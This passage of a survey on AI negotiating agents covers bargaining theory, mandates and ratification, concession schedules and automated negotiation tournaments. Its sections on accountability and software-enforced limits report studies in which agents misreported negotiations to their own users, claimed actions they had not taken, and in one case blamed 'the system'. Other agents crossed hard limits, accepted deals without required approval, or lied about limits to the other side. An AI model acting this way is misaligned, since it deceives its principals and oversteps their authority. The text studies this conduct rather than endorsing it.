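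Current models already act on that incentive. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over groceries. GPT-5.2, itself one of the five, graded how honest agents were about their own limits when at least one side didn't know the other's. The scale ran from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for keeping quiet, and every model averaged below 2. Training agents to earn more made them less honest, and training buyer and seller together reduced the pair's joint gains.

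Even so, the untrained models closed at least 97.5% of their deals in every condition. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the ranges of the buyers' and sellers' limits didn't overlap. The seller of a kilogram of rice always had a limit between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer always had one between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have worked every time.

Building agents that never lie about their limits would not get around the theorem, because principals would then have a reason to lie to their own agents. A buyer who values a house at $20,000, for instance, might enter a limit of $16,000. The theorem is about the interests of the people who hold the values, and its proof already assumes a perfectly honest and discreet mediator.

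Verification is more promising, since a value that the other side can check is no longer private. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for selling inventions. A buyer won't pay for an invention it hasn't seen, but could steal it after seeing it. In the scheme, two AI agents meet inside secure hardware that neither owner can inspect. The seller's agent reveals the invention, and the buyer's agent examines it. If they agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. The protection holds only for secrets below a certain value, which depends on how likely the hardware's operators are to be caught if they break in and how heavy the penalty is.

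The scheme works because an agent can inspect an invention, but it can't inspect a buyer's willingness to pay in the same way. Secure hardware can keep the buyer's stated limit secret, but it can't verify that the stated limit is the true one. Some limits can be backed by evidence. A factory seller with a rival offer of 25 million would gladly show the signed letter. A seller whose best rival offer was 12 million would rather hide it, though a buyer used to seeing such letters might guess that the offer was low.

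Even complete and truthful information doesn't guarantee a deal. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave ten models different amounts of information about the other side. In one-to-one bargaining over a price, where a deal was always possible, xAI's Grok 4.7 agents did agree more often when they learned each other's exact limits instead of only that a deal was possible. Their agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but the split became much more lopsided.

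In double auctions with three buyers and three sellers, most models captured less of the possible gains when they had full information. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6% when agents knew only how the others ranked, and 64.1% when they knew every exact value. With full information, sellers asked for prices further above their costs, and most buyers bid further below their values. A seller who sees that a buyer would pay 90 is tempted to ask for nearly 90, while the buyer, who sees that the seller's cost is only 40, is tempted to bid close to 40. The theorem doesn't imply any losses under full information, so the agents could have avoided all of them.

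Relaxing the theorem's other conditions may help more. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists earlier results in which trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so private information is less of a problem for an agent that can approach hundreds of suppliers than for one dealing with a single landlord. The requirement of voluntary participation could also be relaxed. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention a procedure by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that completes every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but leaves some parties worse off on average than if they had stayed away. Two firms that expect thousands of deals might both accept such rules before they know their values in any particular one. The arrangement would last only if neither firm could withdraw its agent whenever its value in a deal turned out to be unfavorable.

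## Mandates, ratification and accountability

Two firms that agree in advance to complete every worthwhile trade limit what their agents can do later. Most principals do the same on a smaller scale when they instruct a delegate. A company might let its purchasing agent spend up to $10,000 and change the delivery date but not the warranty, and tell it to check with a manager about anything else. These instructions are the agent's mandate, meaning its authority and the limits on it. The instruction to check with the manager is a duty to refer back. A ratification requirement is stricter because no deal binds the company until someone else, such as the board, approves it.

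### Limits and targets

Every task in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test of personal agents described in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), gives the agent two numbers that determine when it must consult the person it represents. For example, someone selling a bicycle could tell an agent to accept $450 or more immediately, ask about offers between $400 and $450, and refuse anything lower. The $400 is a hard limit, which the agent has no authority to cross. If the seller also hopes to get $500, that is a target, which the agent should try to reach but can settle below.

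Agents sometimes fail to distinguish limits from wishes. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent bought one for $900. The article calls the $500 a budget, so the agent seems to have treated a limit as a wish.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent made the opposite mistake. A simulated user called its preferred terms "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned its agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. If the bicycle seller's agent called $500 non-negotiable, it could drive away a buyer who would have paid $460.

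### When a deal needs approval

Like the rigid instructions in Schelling's example, a ratification requirement can strengthen a delegate, who can truthfully say that a higher price won't pass. The political scientist Robert Putnam applied this idea to diplomacy in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which governments bargain with one another and also at home with the groups whose support they need. The agreements those groups would approve make up the negotiator's win-set. A small win-set can be an advantage, since the other side must make an offer inside it or go without a deal. But it leaves fewer possible deals, and if the two sides' win-sets do not overlap, there are none. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but domestic opposition blocked them.

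A small example shows both effects. Suppose the factory from earlier is worth 30 million euros to the buyer, and the buyer's five directors have to vote on the purchase. Some are more cautious than others, and the highest prices they would vote for are 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 million. The seller knows this and makes a single final offer. The seller can ask for 26 million if the buyer requires three votes, 24 million if it requires four, and 22 million if it requires all five.

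A stricter rule therefore saves the company money as long as the seller can accept the lower price. If the seller is equally likely to have a rival offer of 12 million or 23 million, a unanimity rule prevents a deal half the time, because a seller with the 23 million offer won't accept 22 million.

| Votes required | Price | Chance of a deal | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 26 million | 100% | 4 million |
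| 4 of 5 | 24 million | 100% | 6 million |
| 5 of 5 | 22 million | 50% | 4 million |

Requiring unanimity gets the best price but earns the company no more on average than requiring a simple majority. Each failed deal also loses a joint surplus of 7 million.

In *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, Haller and Holden (1997) used a formal model to analyse a trade-off in ratification rules. A group can win a larger share by requiring more than a simple majority, but it then risks a minority rejecting a deal that benefits the group. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo found that a group's total share rises with the majority it requires and does not depend on how many members it has.

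In the factory example, the advantage exists only because the seller makes the final offer. If the buyer made the final offer and knew about the rival one, it would pay barely more than 12 or 23 million under any voting rule. Unanimity would then gain nothing and would still block every deal with the second kind of seller. A strict rule, like a delegate's orders, also helps only if the other side knows about it.

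Hug and Koenig (2002) note that a 1993 collection of diplomatic case studies, which Putnam co-edited, offered hardly any general support for the simple two-level hypothesis. Putnam's main example suggests this may be because a negotiation can change what people at home will approve. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, the United States to free its oil prices, and Japan to aim for faster growth. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public while privately favouring the stimulus, and American negotiators occasionally invited other countries to press them harder on oil imports.

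Similarly, if a company's engineers want to buy a machine that the finance department opposes, they may be glad when the supplier insists on a quick answer. A delegate working for both departments needs to know which of them can change its mandate.

### Negotiating in front of an audience

A delegate whose deal needs approval also knows that someone will judge its work. Psychologists call this accountability and have studied how it affects bargaining. In *Looking Tough* (1979), Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton had people negotiate on behalf of a constituent in a task where both sides could gain by giving way on different issues. Negotiators whose constituent was watching relied more on pressure tactics, and the two sides together gained less than when nobody watched.

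Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found that accountability can also have the opposite effect. In *Accountability to Constituents* (1984), they varied whether negotiators were accountable to constituents and whether they expected to cooperate with the other negotiator afterwards. Accountability raised joint gains among negotiators who expected to cooperate and lowered them among those who did not. Accountable negotiators probably won't settle for a poor result. If they also need to stay on good terms with the other side, they can't force a good one, so they probably look for trades that help both.

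Across a larger body of research, accountability doesn't seem to have an especially strong effect on how readily negotiators compromise. *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1994) used 25 years of published experiments to compare nine influences on compromise. The strongest were time pressure, preparation, the distance between opening positions, and whether the negotiator saw the task as cooperative or competitive. Accountability and representing a group had significantly weaker effects, and being visible to onlookers had one of the two weakest. This is evidence against an older view, which Druckman set out to test in a 1993 working paper, that loyalty to a group is the main reason representatives refuse to compromise.

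The average may understate the importance of accountability, though, because accountability could make some negotiators more cooperative and others less, and pooling the studies would partly cancel out the two effects. Druckman also found that orientation had a particularly strong effect when constituents or the experimenter told negotiators which approach to take. So an audience may influence negotiators mostly through what they believe it wants.

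The psychologists Gelfand and Realo treat accountability as a way of enforcing norms, and note that researchers had developed and tested accountability theory mainly on Western participants. On their view, being accountable should make negotiators tougher when their audience values toughness and more accommodating when it values good relations.

In *Unfixing the Fixed Pie*, De Dreu, Koole and Steinel told some negotiators that they would have to account for how they negotiated. These negotiators became less likely to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and found more agreements that benefited both. A principal who reviews how a delegate bargained may therefore get better results than one who looks only at the final price.

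### The audience of an AI agent

A language model has no standing in a group to lose, so it can't feel the social pressure that probably explains much of the human behaviour. But developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which may teach them to please whoever they are talking to. A company could also collect user ratings after each deal, or have a manager read the logs, and use either to train or replace the agent.

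The experiment by Pan and colleagues comes closest to repeating the human studies with AI. It covered 11,200 runs with eight models and seven bargaining games. In one condition, the agent received its user's preferences in writing and bargained alone. In another, it had to learn them from a simulated user, could consult that user throughout, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. The other side's agent ran on the same model and had no user present.

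Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. They also presented a flexible preference as a hard limit in 17.4% of runs, up from 2.9%, though this tactic had little relation to their earnings.

The gains were largest in haggling over the price of a single good (35.8%) and in splitting $100 (25.9%), where one side's gain is the other's loss. In two games where the sides valued the items differently and could both gain by trading, the user made no significant difference. This partly resembles the human pattern, since agents with an audience pushed harder but didn't get better at finding trades.

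The user also supplied information and advice. When it answered every question with a neutral line such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain in earnings disappeared. When it took part properly in the opening conversation and was passive afterwards, the gain was 7.0%. The user's input therefore seems to have produced the better results. An approval step that the user never seriously uses probably adds no bargaining power.

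The mere presence of a user seemed to cause misconduct. With an active user, agents misled their own user in 14.3% of runs, by misreporting the negotiation, claiming to have done things they had not done, or inventing reasons to hurry. With the neutral user, they did so in 8.6%. One agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Misconduct towards the other side, such as false or unsupported statements, also rose, from 2.6% of runs without a user to 5.5% with an active one. Neither kind of misconduct had any measurable link to earnings.

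Misreporting by agents was a serious problem for ratification because the users could not see the negotiation and had to rely on the agent's account. In one run, an agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. A user deciding whether to approve a deal should therefore see the offers as well as the agent's summary.

A rating at the end of the deal has a similar weakness. A user who sees only the final price can't tell whether a better one was possible, so an agent trained on such ratings could learn to sound tough, or to make a bad deal sound good. A reviewer with the full log can check whether the agent missed a useful trade or walked away too early. This is closer to the accountability that helped the negotiators De Dreu and colleagues studied, although it may not affect a language model the same way.

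### Limits that software enforces

A mandate written into a prompt depends on the model obeying it. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They agreed to terms worse than the hard limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model. In 2% to 23%, they accepted a deal without asking for the principal's required approval or shared a protected document without asking. In some tasks the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. Liu ran these models with little or no step-by-step reasoning and did not test the leading commercial models, which may well do better.

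*Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a paper on procurement agents, recommends enforcing price caps outside the language model, and some payment systems for AI agents now do so. According to *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), the agent never holds the customer's card. Instead, each purchase carries a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the customer authorised, including a spending cap, merchant restrictions and an expiry date. Software derives the mandate from the customer's own words. A request for the cheapest direct flight to Denver next Friday, for under $400, might become a $400 cap on a single air-travel purchase with a fixed date.

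This translation keeps the customer's spending limit but drops the target. An agent that pays $399 when another airline charges $250 has stayed within the mandate, even though the customer asked for the cheapest flight. It could also book a flight with two stops, since the mandate doesn't require a direct one. A spending cap controls only the walk-away point, which is one of the four parts of a firmness profile. The agent can still open too low, concede too fast or give way on the wrong issue.

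Companies can combine a cap with an approval step. *When your agent negotiates against someone else's*, from the business software industry group MACH Alliance, describes an agent that accepts offers within its mandate and holds others for a person to decide. A kill switch stops every live negotiation and cancels permission to pay for any deal that hasn't closed.

Keeping the limit secret is harder than enforcing it. The developers automatically check the agent's outgoing messages for private figures, comparing numerical values instead of text because they had found the same figure written as "9.168k" and once in full-width digits, a wider form of the usual numerals. In Liu's experiments, 16 of the 17 models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it. Disclosure rates ranged from 2% to 80% of negotiations. The code Liu added to one model to stop unauthorised deals prevented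 nearly all of them but didn't reduce disclosure, because it didn't inspect the messages.

A careful rule-based program in the same test captured 70% of the available surplus on average, but its surplus fell to zero when Liu added one sentence leaking the principal's limit. The scripted counterpart always exploits a known limit fully, which Liu notes is harsher than how current language models behave.

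The timing of an approval step can also reveal the agent's limit. If a purchasing agent accepts $9,000 within a second but takes a day to answer a request for $9,200, the supplier learns roughly how much the agent can accept without approval. The supplier can then ask for just under that amount every time. Delaying every acceptance by a similar period would hide the difference but slow down deals.

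Approval also takes people's time. If a company runs 2,000 negotiations at once and refers a tenth of them to a manager, the manager has 200 decisions to make. With that many decisions, many managers would approve nearly everything. Suppliers who noticed this would have no reason to lower their prices to get a deal approved.

### When two fair rules block a trade

A principal can also give its agent a rule for dividing the surplus instead of a fixed limit. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who both do this. The seller's agent sets a price that leaves the buyer a share *η* of what the product is worth to the buyer. The buyer's agent accepts only if the buyer keeps at least a share *σ*. The agents have different data, so the seller's agent estimates the product's value as *m*ₛ and the buyer's agent estimates it as *m*ᵦ. They trade only if

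(1 − *η*)*m*ₛ ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*ᵦ.

Suppose both principals think it fair for the buyer to keep 20% of the value. The seller's agent estimates the value at $110 and asks for $88. The buyer's agent estimates it at $100 and refuses to pay more than $80. The agents don't trade, even though their principals agree on what is fair and a price of $84 might have suited both. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not help, because the buyer's agent would still have the lower estimate. Sharing data might help, because if both agents settled on an estimate of $105, the asking price and the buyer's cap would both be $84.

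When the two rules are the same, the deal fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's, however small the difference. If each agent is equally likely to have the higher estimate, half of all trades fail. A little slack prevents most of these failures. If the seller left the buyer 25% and the buyer required only 20%, they would still trade when the seller's estimate was up to 6.7% higher.

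The problem also depends on the seller's rule setting an exact price. Later in the paper, Xie treats the seller's promise as a price ceiling, which would let the agent ask for $80 instead of $88. A seller who wants to be fair should therefore probably tell its agent to leave the buyer at least 20%, rather than exactly 20%. The agent may still ask for too much, since it doesn't know the buyer's cap.

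Xie also argues that proof of how an agent sets its prices could persuade principals to loosen their mandates. A buyer who can't check the seller's conduct has reason to demand a large share as protection. In Xie's numerical example, the product is worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer. The buyer demands 25% of the estimated value when the seller's conduct is hidden, but only 5% when the seller can prove that its agent is following a restrained pricing rule. The seller gives up its freedom to charge more, but its average payoff before the cost of providing the proof rises from 0.85 to 1.10 because the buyer's agent accepts higher prices.

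The example shows that this can happen, but the result is sensitive to how much a strict mandate costs the buyer, partly because the agent rejects some good offers. Xie sets this cost at 0.223. With the example's other numbers unchanged, proof affects the buyer's demand only if the cost is between about 0.220 and 0.228. Below that range, the buyer would demand 25% even with proof, and above it, the buyer would demand only 5% even without proof.

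## Concession schedules and which ones win tournaments

A concession schedule is the rule for how fast a delegate moves toward the limit set by its mandate. A buyer with a limit of 200 could offer 200 in the first minute or hold it back until the last. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, set out families of these rules that researchers still use. They developed the rules for software that negotiated who would do which work, and by when, as British Telecom prepared customer quotes.

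### Conceding by the clock

The simplest schedules depend only on time. Suppose a buyer opens at 100, can pay up to 200 and has to finish by time *T*. By time *t*, it has conceded this share of the distance between the two prices:

(*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*)

The number *β* sets the shape of the path of offers. Halfway through the negotiation, a buyer with a *β* of 0.2 has offered about 103, while one with a *β* of 5 has offered about 187.

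| Time used | Offer if *β* = 0.2 | Offer if *β* = 1 | Offer if *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 125 | 176 |
| 50% | 103 | 150 | 187 |
| 90% | 159 | 190 | 198 |
| 100% | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Researchers call a schedule with a *β* below 1 "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to move. A schedule with a *β* above 1 is a "conceder". With either schedule, the agent accepts the other side's offer once it is better than the one the agent was about to make.

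Suppose the seller opens at 220, would accept as little as 120 and has the same deadline as the buyer. If both sides concede at a steady rate, they meet at 160 after 60% of the time. If only the buyer switches to a *β* of 0.2, they meet at about 138 after 82% of the time, and the buyer's surplus rises from 40 to 62. If the seller then switches too, they meet at 160 again, but after 90% of the time. They can't reach an impasse in this example because both sides concede to their limits by the deadline and the limits overlap. Each side therefore gets a better price by being firmer, but if a delayed deal is worth less to them, both end up worse off than if they had both conceded steadily.

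The risk returns when the deadlines differ. A seller with 50% more time than the buyer and a *β* of 0.2 is still asking for 207 when the buyer has to leave. A seller that conceded at a steady rate would have sold well before then.

Faratin and colleagues paired different schedules in two hundred randomly generated settings. Steady agents did best when deadlines were long, although the researchers had expected Boulware agents to earn the most. Boulware agents got good prices when they reached a deal, but they reached significantly fewer deals. When deadlines were short, they did worse than even the conceders, and steady agents still did best. The researchers drew each side's deadline separately, so mismatches like the one above probably explain many of the failures to reach a deal.

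A schedule that follows only the clock is easy to exploit. A seller who knows the buyer's deadline can refuse every offer and collect 200 at the end, and a low *β* only makes the seller wait longer. A Boulware buyer concedes slowly at first but still offers its limit at the deadline. As Faratin and colleagues note, the original Boulware tactic assumed a narrow range between the first offer and the limit, so the final offer was close to the first. A principal with a wider range needs to hide its deadline or set a tighter walk-away point.

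Some of their other schedules depend on a resource other than time, such as the number of sellers still negotiating. In one, the share conceded is *e*^(−*n*), where *n* is the number of sellers. The buyer in the example would offer 137 if there were one seller but only 105 if there were three.

### Conceding in response

Other schedules copy the counterpart. Suppose the seller has asked for 240, then 220, then 200, and the buyer's last offer was 110. Its next offer depends on which of three rules it uses:

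- Relative tit-for-tat copies the latest percentage change. The ratio of 220 to 200 is 1.1, so the buyer offers 121.
- Absolute tit-for-tat copies the latest change in money. The seller came down by 20, so the buyer offers 130. The full rule also adds or subtracts a small random amount, which can help an agent that is stuck.
- Averaged tit-for-tat compares the latest price with an older one. Over the last two steps the ratio is 240 to 200, or 1.2, so the buyer offers 132.

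None of these rules takes the buyer above its limit of 200. The third rule's name is misleading because its formula doesn't divide by the number of steps, so with a two-step window the buyer answers each of the seller's concessions twice.

Copying the other side's concessions protects a buyer from a seller who waits, because the buyer stops conceding when the seller does. For the same reason, two copying agents can get stuck, and a copying agent will reach no deal with a counterpart who never concedes.

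These rules also respond to price changes that give up nothing. A seller who expects absolute tit-for-tat can open at 260 instead of 200, then drop to 200. The seller loses nothing it hoped to get, but the buyer moves from 110 to 170. Relative tit-for-tat has a different flaw, in that it hurts the side quoting the higher price. If the buyer goes from 110 to 121 and a seller at 200 matches the ratio, the seller drops to about 182, giving up 18 in return for 11. In the first round of experiments by Faratin and colleagues, buyers earned more than sellers, and the gap shrank when the researchers took the copying rules out.

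An agent can also mix rules by taking a weighted average of their offers. If its clock rule gives 104 and its copying rule gives 120, and the clock rule has three times the weight, the agent offers 108. It can shift the weights as the deadline approaches.

### How the competition works

The yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) tests schedules like these against one another. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analysed the 2011 season in detail. Eighteen teams each submitted an agent and a scenario, and the best eight reached the final.

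A scenario consists of a domain, which lists the issues and the possible values of each, and a scoring function for each side, which rates every possible deal from 0 to 1. Agents knew their own scoring function but not their counterpart's. The smallest scenario in the final had 3 possible deals and the largest had 390,625. Agents took turns making offers for up to three minutes, and if they didn't agree, both scored zero.

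In half of the final's scenarios, deals also lost value over time. With time running from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, a deal worth *U* at time *t* scored

*U* × *d*^*t*,

where *d* is the discount factor. The lowest value of *d* in the final was 0.424, which meant that a deal at the last moment lost 58% of its value. At that rate, the two Boulware agents who met at 160 in the earlier example would each end up 23% worse off than the two steady ones.

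Every finalist met every other in all eight scenarios, taking each side in turn. The organisers ranked them by their average score.

### How firm the winner was

HardHeaded, written by a team at TU Delft, won the final with an average score of 0.749. It lowered its demands along a preset curve, and among offers that were about equally good for itself, it picked the one it estimated was best for the counterpart. Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan University, came a close second with 0.740. It conceded a little at first to find out whether the counterpart was adapting to it. If so, it then conceded almost nothing, but if the counterpart conceded even less than it did, Gahboninho backed down.

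Baarslag and colleagues measured each finalist's firmness by its concession rate, or how far its softest offer had moved from its own favourite deal towards the counterpart's. In the Nice or Die scenario, an agent's favourite deal was worth 1 to it, an equal compromise was worth 0.3, and the counterpart's favourite was worth 0.16. An agent that offered the compromise had conceded 0.7 out of a possible 0.84, or 83%. The researchers ran every finalist against one program that conceded steadily and another that never conceded.

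| Agent, in final order | Conceded to the steady conceder | Conceded to the program that never moved | Score in the final | Score against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 4% | 62% | 0.749 | 0.576 |
| Gahboninho | 22% | 91% | 0.740 | 0.713 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 42% | 99% | 0.686 | 0.776 |
| AgentK2 | 23% | 44% | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| TheNegotiator | 7% | 100% | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| BRAMAgent | 14% | 64% | 0.680 | 0.615 |
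| Nice Tit-For-Tat | 17% | 88% | 0.678 | 0.634 |
| ValueModelAgent | 24% | 67% | 0.617 | 0.593 |

Firm agents did better against the steady conceder, since they only had to wait for better offers. Across the finalists and five simpler programs, concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in scores against this opponent. Against the program that never conceded, an agent had to concede to score anything, but concession rate accounted for only 20% of the variation.

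HardHeaded conceded less to the steady conceder than any other finalist did, but conceding little wasn't enough on its own to win. TheNegotiator conceded almost as little and finished in the middle of the table, where the differences between fourth and seventh place weren't statistically significant. TheNegotiator was the only finalist that didn't try to model its counterpart.

A badly chosen walk-away point can sharply lower an agent's score, as it did for ValueModelAgent. The agent refused every deal worth less than 0.7 to it before discounting, even though failing to agree was worth zero. In Nice or Die, this ruled out every deal except the best one for itself, and it averaged 0.137. In Energy, the largest scenario and one with strongly opposed interests, it averaged 0.037. Its average over the other six scenarios was 0.793, second only to HardHeaded's 0.797, but the two failures put it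 last overall.

### Recent seasons

Later seasons have changed the task, so their winners aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. In the main league in 2025, a "centre" agent negotiated with several "edge" agents one after another, and its score depended on the whole set of deals. A job hunter, for instance, benefited only from its best offer. According to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, two agents shared first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL searched through possible future deals before deciding what to offer. SAC Agent used a time-dependent schedule and had learned by trial and error how fast to concede. Aydoğan and colleagues don't report concession rates, so it isn't clear how firm either winner was.

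The rankings also changed a lot between qualifying and the final. In ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025), UfunATAgent ranked eleventh of the twelve finalists on qualifying scores but came third in the final. ProbaBot, second in qualifying, didn't make the top three.

In a separate league, agents run simulated factories that must buy materials and sell products every day and pay penalties when they fall short. Three new agents tied for first place in its simpler track in 2025, with scores between 1.0892 and 1.0896. Two of them took quite different approaches to bargaining. AlmostEqualAgent shared the surplus to reach agreements quickly, while CostAverseAgent put avoiding losses ahead of seeking profit.

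The 2026 league rewarded deception as well as good deals. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), each agent first scored its surplus as a share of the most it could have gained. The two agents then divided one extra point according to how well each had worked out the other's preferences. An agent that revealed little about its own preferences could therefore score even without a deal.

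The season shows how much a ranking can depend on who enters. *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) covers a practice tournament in May with five competitors. A Boulware agent came first with 5,075 points, although it scored zero in at least a quarter of its negotiations. The league's default agent came second with 4,862, and a steady agent came third. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) shows the same default agent in last place, with 1,245 points, among the roughly 40 agents on the season's leaderboard when it closed. The leaderboard is separate from the final, whose winners ANAC announced in August.

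### What a ranking depends on

The 2011 results are detailed enough to show who would have won if any one condition had been different, and they show that HardHeaded could easily have lost.

The result depended first on the set of opponents. HardHeaded won the final, but Gahboninho had easily won the qualifying round, 0.756 to 0.708, when the field included ten weaker agents. Some of the reversal may have come from the smaller set of scenarios, or from changes that teams made to their agents between rounds. The final also left out matches between copies of the same agent. With those matches included, Gahboninho would have won 0.736 to 0.727. Of the finalists, HardHeaded scored worst against its own copy, and IAMhaggler2011, which conceded the most, scored best. In the Energy scenario, two copies of HardHeaded never reached an agreement.

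Discounting also affected which agent did best. Gahboninho had the highest average in the four scenarios where deals kept their full value, scoring 0.776 to HardHeaded's 0.759. IAMhaggler2011 led in the four with discounting, scoring 0.751 to HardHeaded's 0.738. HardHeaded came first overall only because it did fairly well in both groups. IAMhaggler2011 had its two best results relative to the other agents in the two scenarios with the heaviest discounting, as expected of an agent that settles early. Those scenarios were also small and had many deals that suited both sides, so speed may not be the whole explanation.

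Some results depend on the type of scenario. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe Dave de Jonge's work on MiCRO, an agent that neither learns nor models its counterpart. It ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and moves one place down the list only when the counterpart makes a new offer. MiCRO beat the strongest agents from four ANAC seasons by exploiting regularities in the competition's standard scenarios. In a freight tournament that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran, which varied the balance of supply and demand, no program led in every condition.

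The scoring rule also determines which behaviour wins. Baarslag and colleagues considered ranking agents by the number of negotiations in which they outscored their counterpart. They warned that this would encourage spite, since an agent could gain by delaying a deal that was losing value for both sides. The 2022 league used joint welfare as a second measure, according to *ChargingBoul* (2025), a paper about one of its entrants. An agent that takes an extra 0.1 from its counterpart gains nothing on that measure.

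### If entrants could switch

A ranking describes the results for a fixed field of agents. Baarslag and colleagues also asked what would happen if entrants could drop their own agent and copy another finalist's. They calculated the results of all 6,435 possible fields of eight from the average score for each pair of agents, including an agent paired with its own copy. In each field, they made the single switch that would help one entrant the most, then repeated this until nobody could gain or the switches began to cycle.

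When entrants could choose only among the top three agents, 92% of the starting fields ended with eight copies of Gahboninho. The margin was small, since Gahboninho scored 0.713 against a copy of itself and HardHeaded scored 0.706 against Gahboninho. The remaining fields ended with six copies of HardHeaded and two of IAMhaggler2011.

When entrants could choose among all eight finalists, 37% of the starting fields ended with seven copies of Gahboninho and one Nice Tit-For-Tat. The other 63% led to a repeating cycle. HardHeaded had the highest score in every field in the cycle, but some entrant could always do better by switching strategies.

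The outcome also varied by scenario. In Energy, every starting field led to seven copies of Gahboninho and one HardHeaded. HardHeaded scored the most, but the other seven had no reason to copy it, because two HardHeaded agents would get nothing from each other. As in the earlier example of delegates who demand 0.7, firmness helps only while enough counterparts are flexible. In Grocery, just over half of the starting fields ended with eight copies of IAMhaggler2011. Most possible deals there were poor for both sides, and tough agents rarely explored enough of them to find the good ones.

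This analysis is better than the ranking for predicting what would happen if many firms adopted a successful agent. Eight copies of HardHeaded would average 0.576, less than the last-placed agent scored in the final. But entrants in the analysis can choose only from eight existing programs, and someone could write a ninth that exploits Gahboninho.

### From a ranking to a firmness setting

A tournament win is good evidence that an agent's whole strategy scored well against the opponents it faced. It is weaker evidence about firmness, because the finalists also differed in how they modelled their opponents and searched for offers.

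Contestants can also benefit from toughness because it lowers a rival's score, which most principals have no reason to want. In Nice or Die, an agent that accepts its counterpart's favourite deal gets 0.16 and gives its rival a full point. An agent that refuses gives up 0.16 but lowers the rival's total by much more, which can improve the agent's ranking. A company buying office supplies isn't ranked against its supplier, so the same refusal would only lose it money.

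The 2011 rules left out several other things that matter to a principal. Agents couldn't remember earlier meetings, so reputation could neither help nor hurt them. Every deal was at least as good as an impasse, so the final could not show which agents knew when to walk away. Agents could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, so a firm agent had far more chances to find an acceptable deal than it would when writing to a human supplier. Competitions between language models can have similar gaps. The one run by Vaccaro and colleagues likewise shows what worked against the agents that people happened to enter.

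The scores for each pair of agents are more useful than the ranking to a principal choosing an agent, because the principal can weight them by the counterparts it expects to meet. If a firm in 2011 had expected half of its counterparts to use HardHeaded and half to use Gahboninho, its best choice would have been Nice Tit-For-Tat, which came seventh in the final but would have averaged 0.679 against those two. HardHeaded would have averaged 0.641 and Gahboninho 0.644.

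## Holding to interests while varying the terms

HardHeaded, the 2011 tournament winner, conceded very little, but it chose among similarly good offers with its counterpart in mind. The psychologist Dean Pruitt used the term "firm flexibility" for this kind of bargaining, in which a negotiator refuses to lower its overall aim but stays open about how to meet it. In a compromise, both sides lower their aims until they can agree. A negotiator that is rigid on every issue keeps its aim but accepts only one way of reaching it.

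### Interests and positions

This idea is close to the distinction between interests and positions that Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized in *Getting to Yes* (1981). An interest is an underlying need, while a position is a specific demand on a specific issue. Loewenstein and Brett, in *Goal Framing Predicts Strategy Revision*, illustrate the distinction with a story from the management writer Mary Parker Follett. At a hillside creamery, dairy farmers coming down the hill and those coming up each demanded to unload first, because nobody wanted to wait on a slope. Moving the platform allowed both groups to unload at once. Taking turns would have been a compromise that still left somebody waiting on the slope.

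Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, calls this kind of solution bridging. A new option meets each side's most important interest, though neither side gets its original demand. A simpler method is logrolling, in which each side gives way on issues it cares less about in return for concessions on those it cares more about.

Bridging usually requires some knowledge of the interests behind a demand. At the end of the 1973 war, Israel and Egypt both wanted control of the road that supplied a surrounded Egyptian army. According to *International Negotiation* (Bendahmane and McDonald, 1984), Israel wanted actual control, to be sure that no military supplies got through, while Egypt wanted to avoid the appearance of Israeli control. Henry Kissinger, the mediator, could build a formula around both interests because they didn't conflict.

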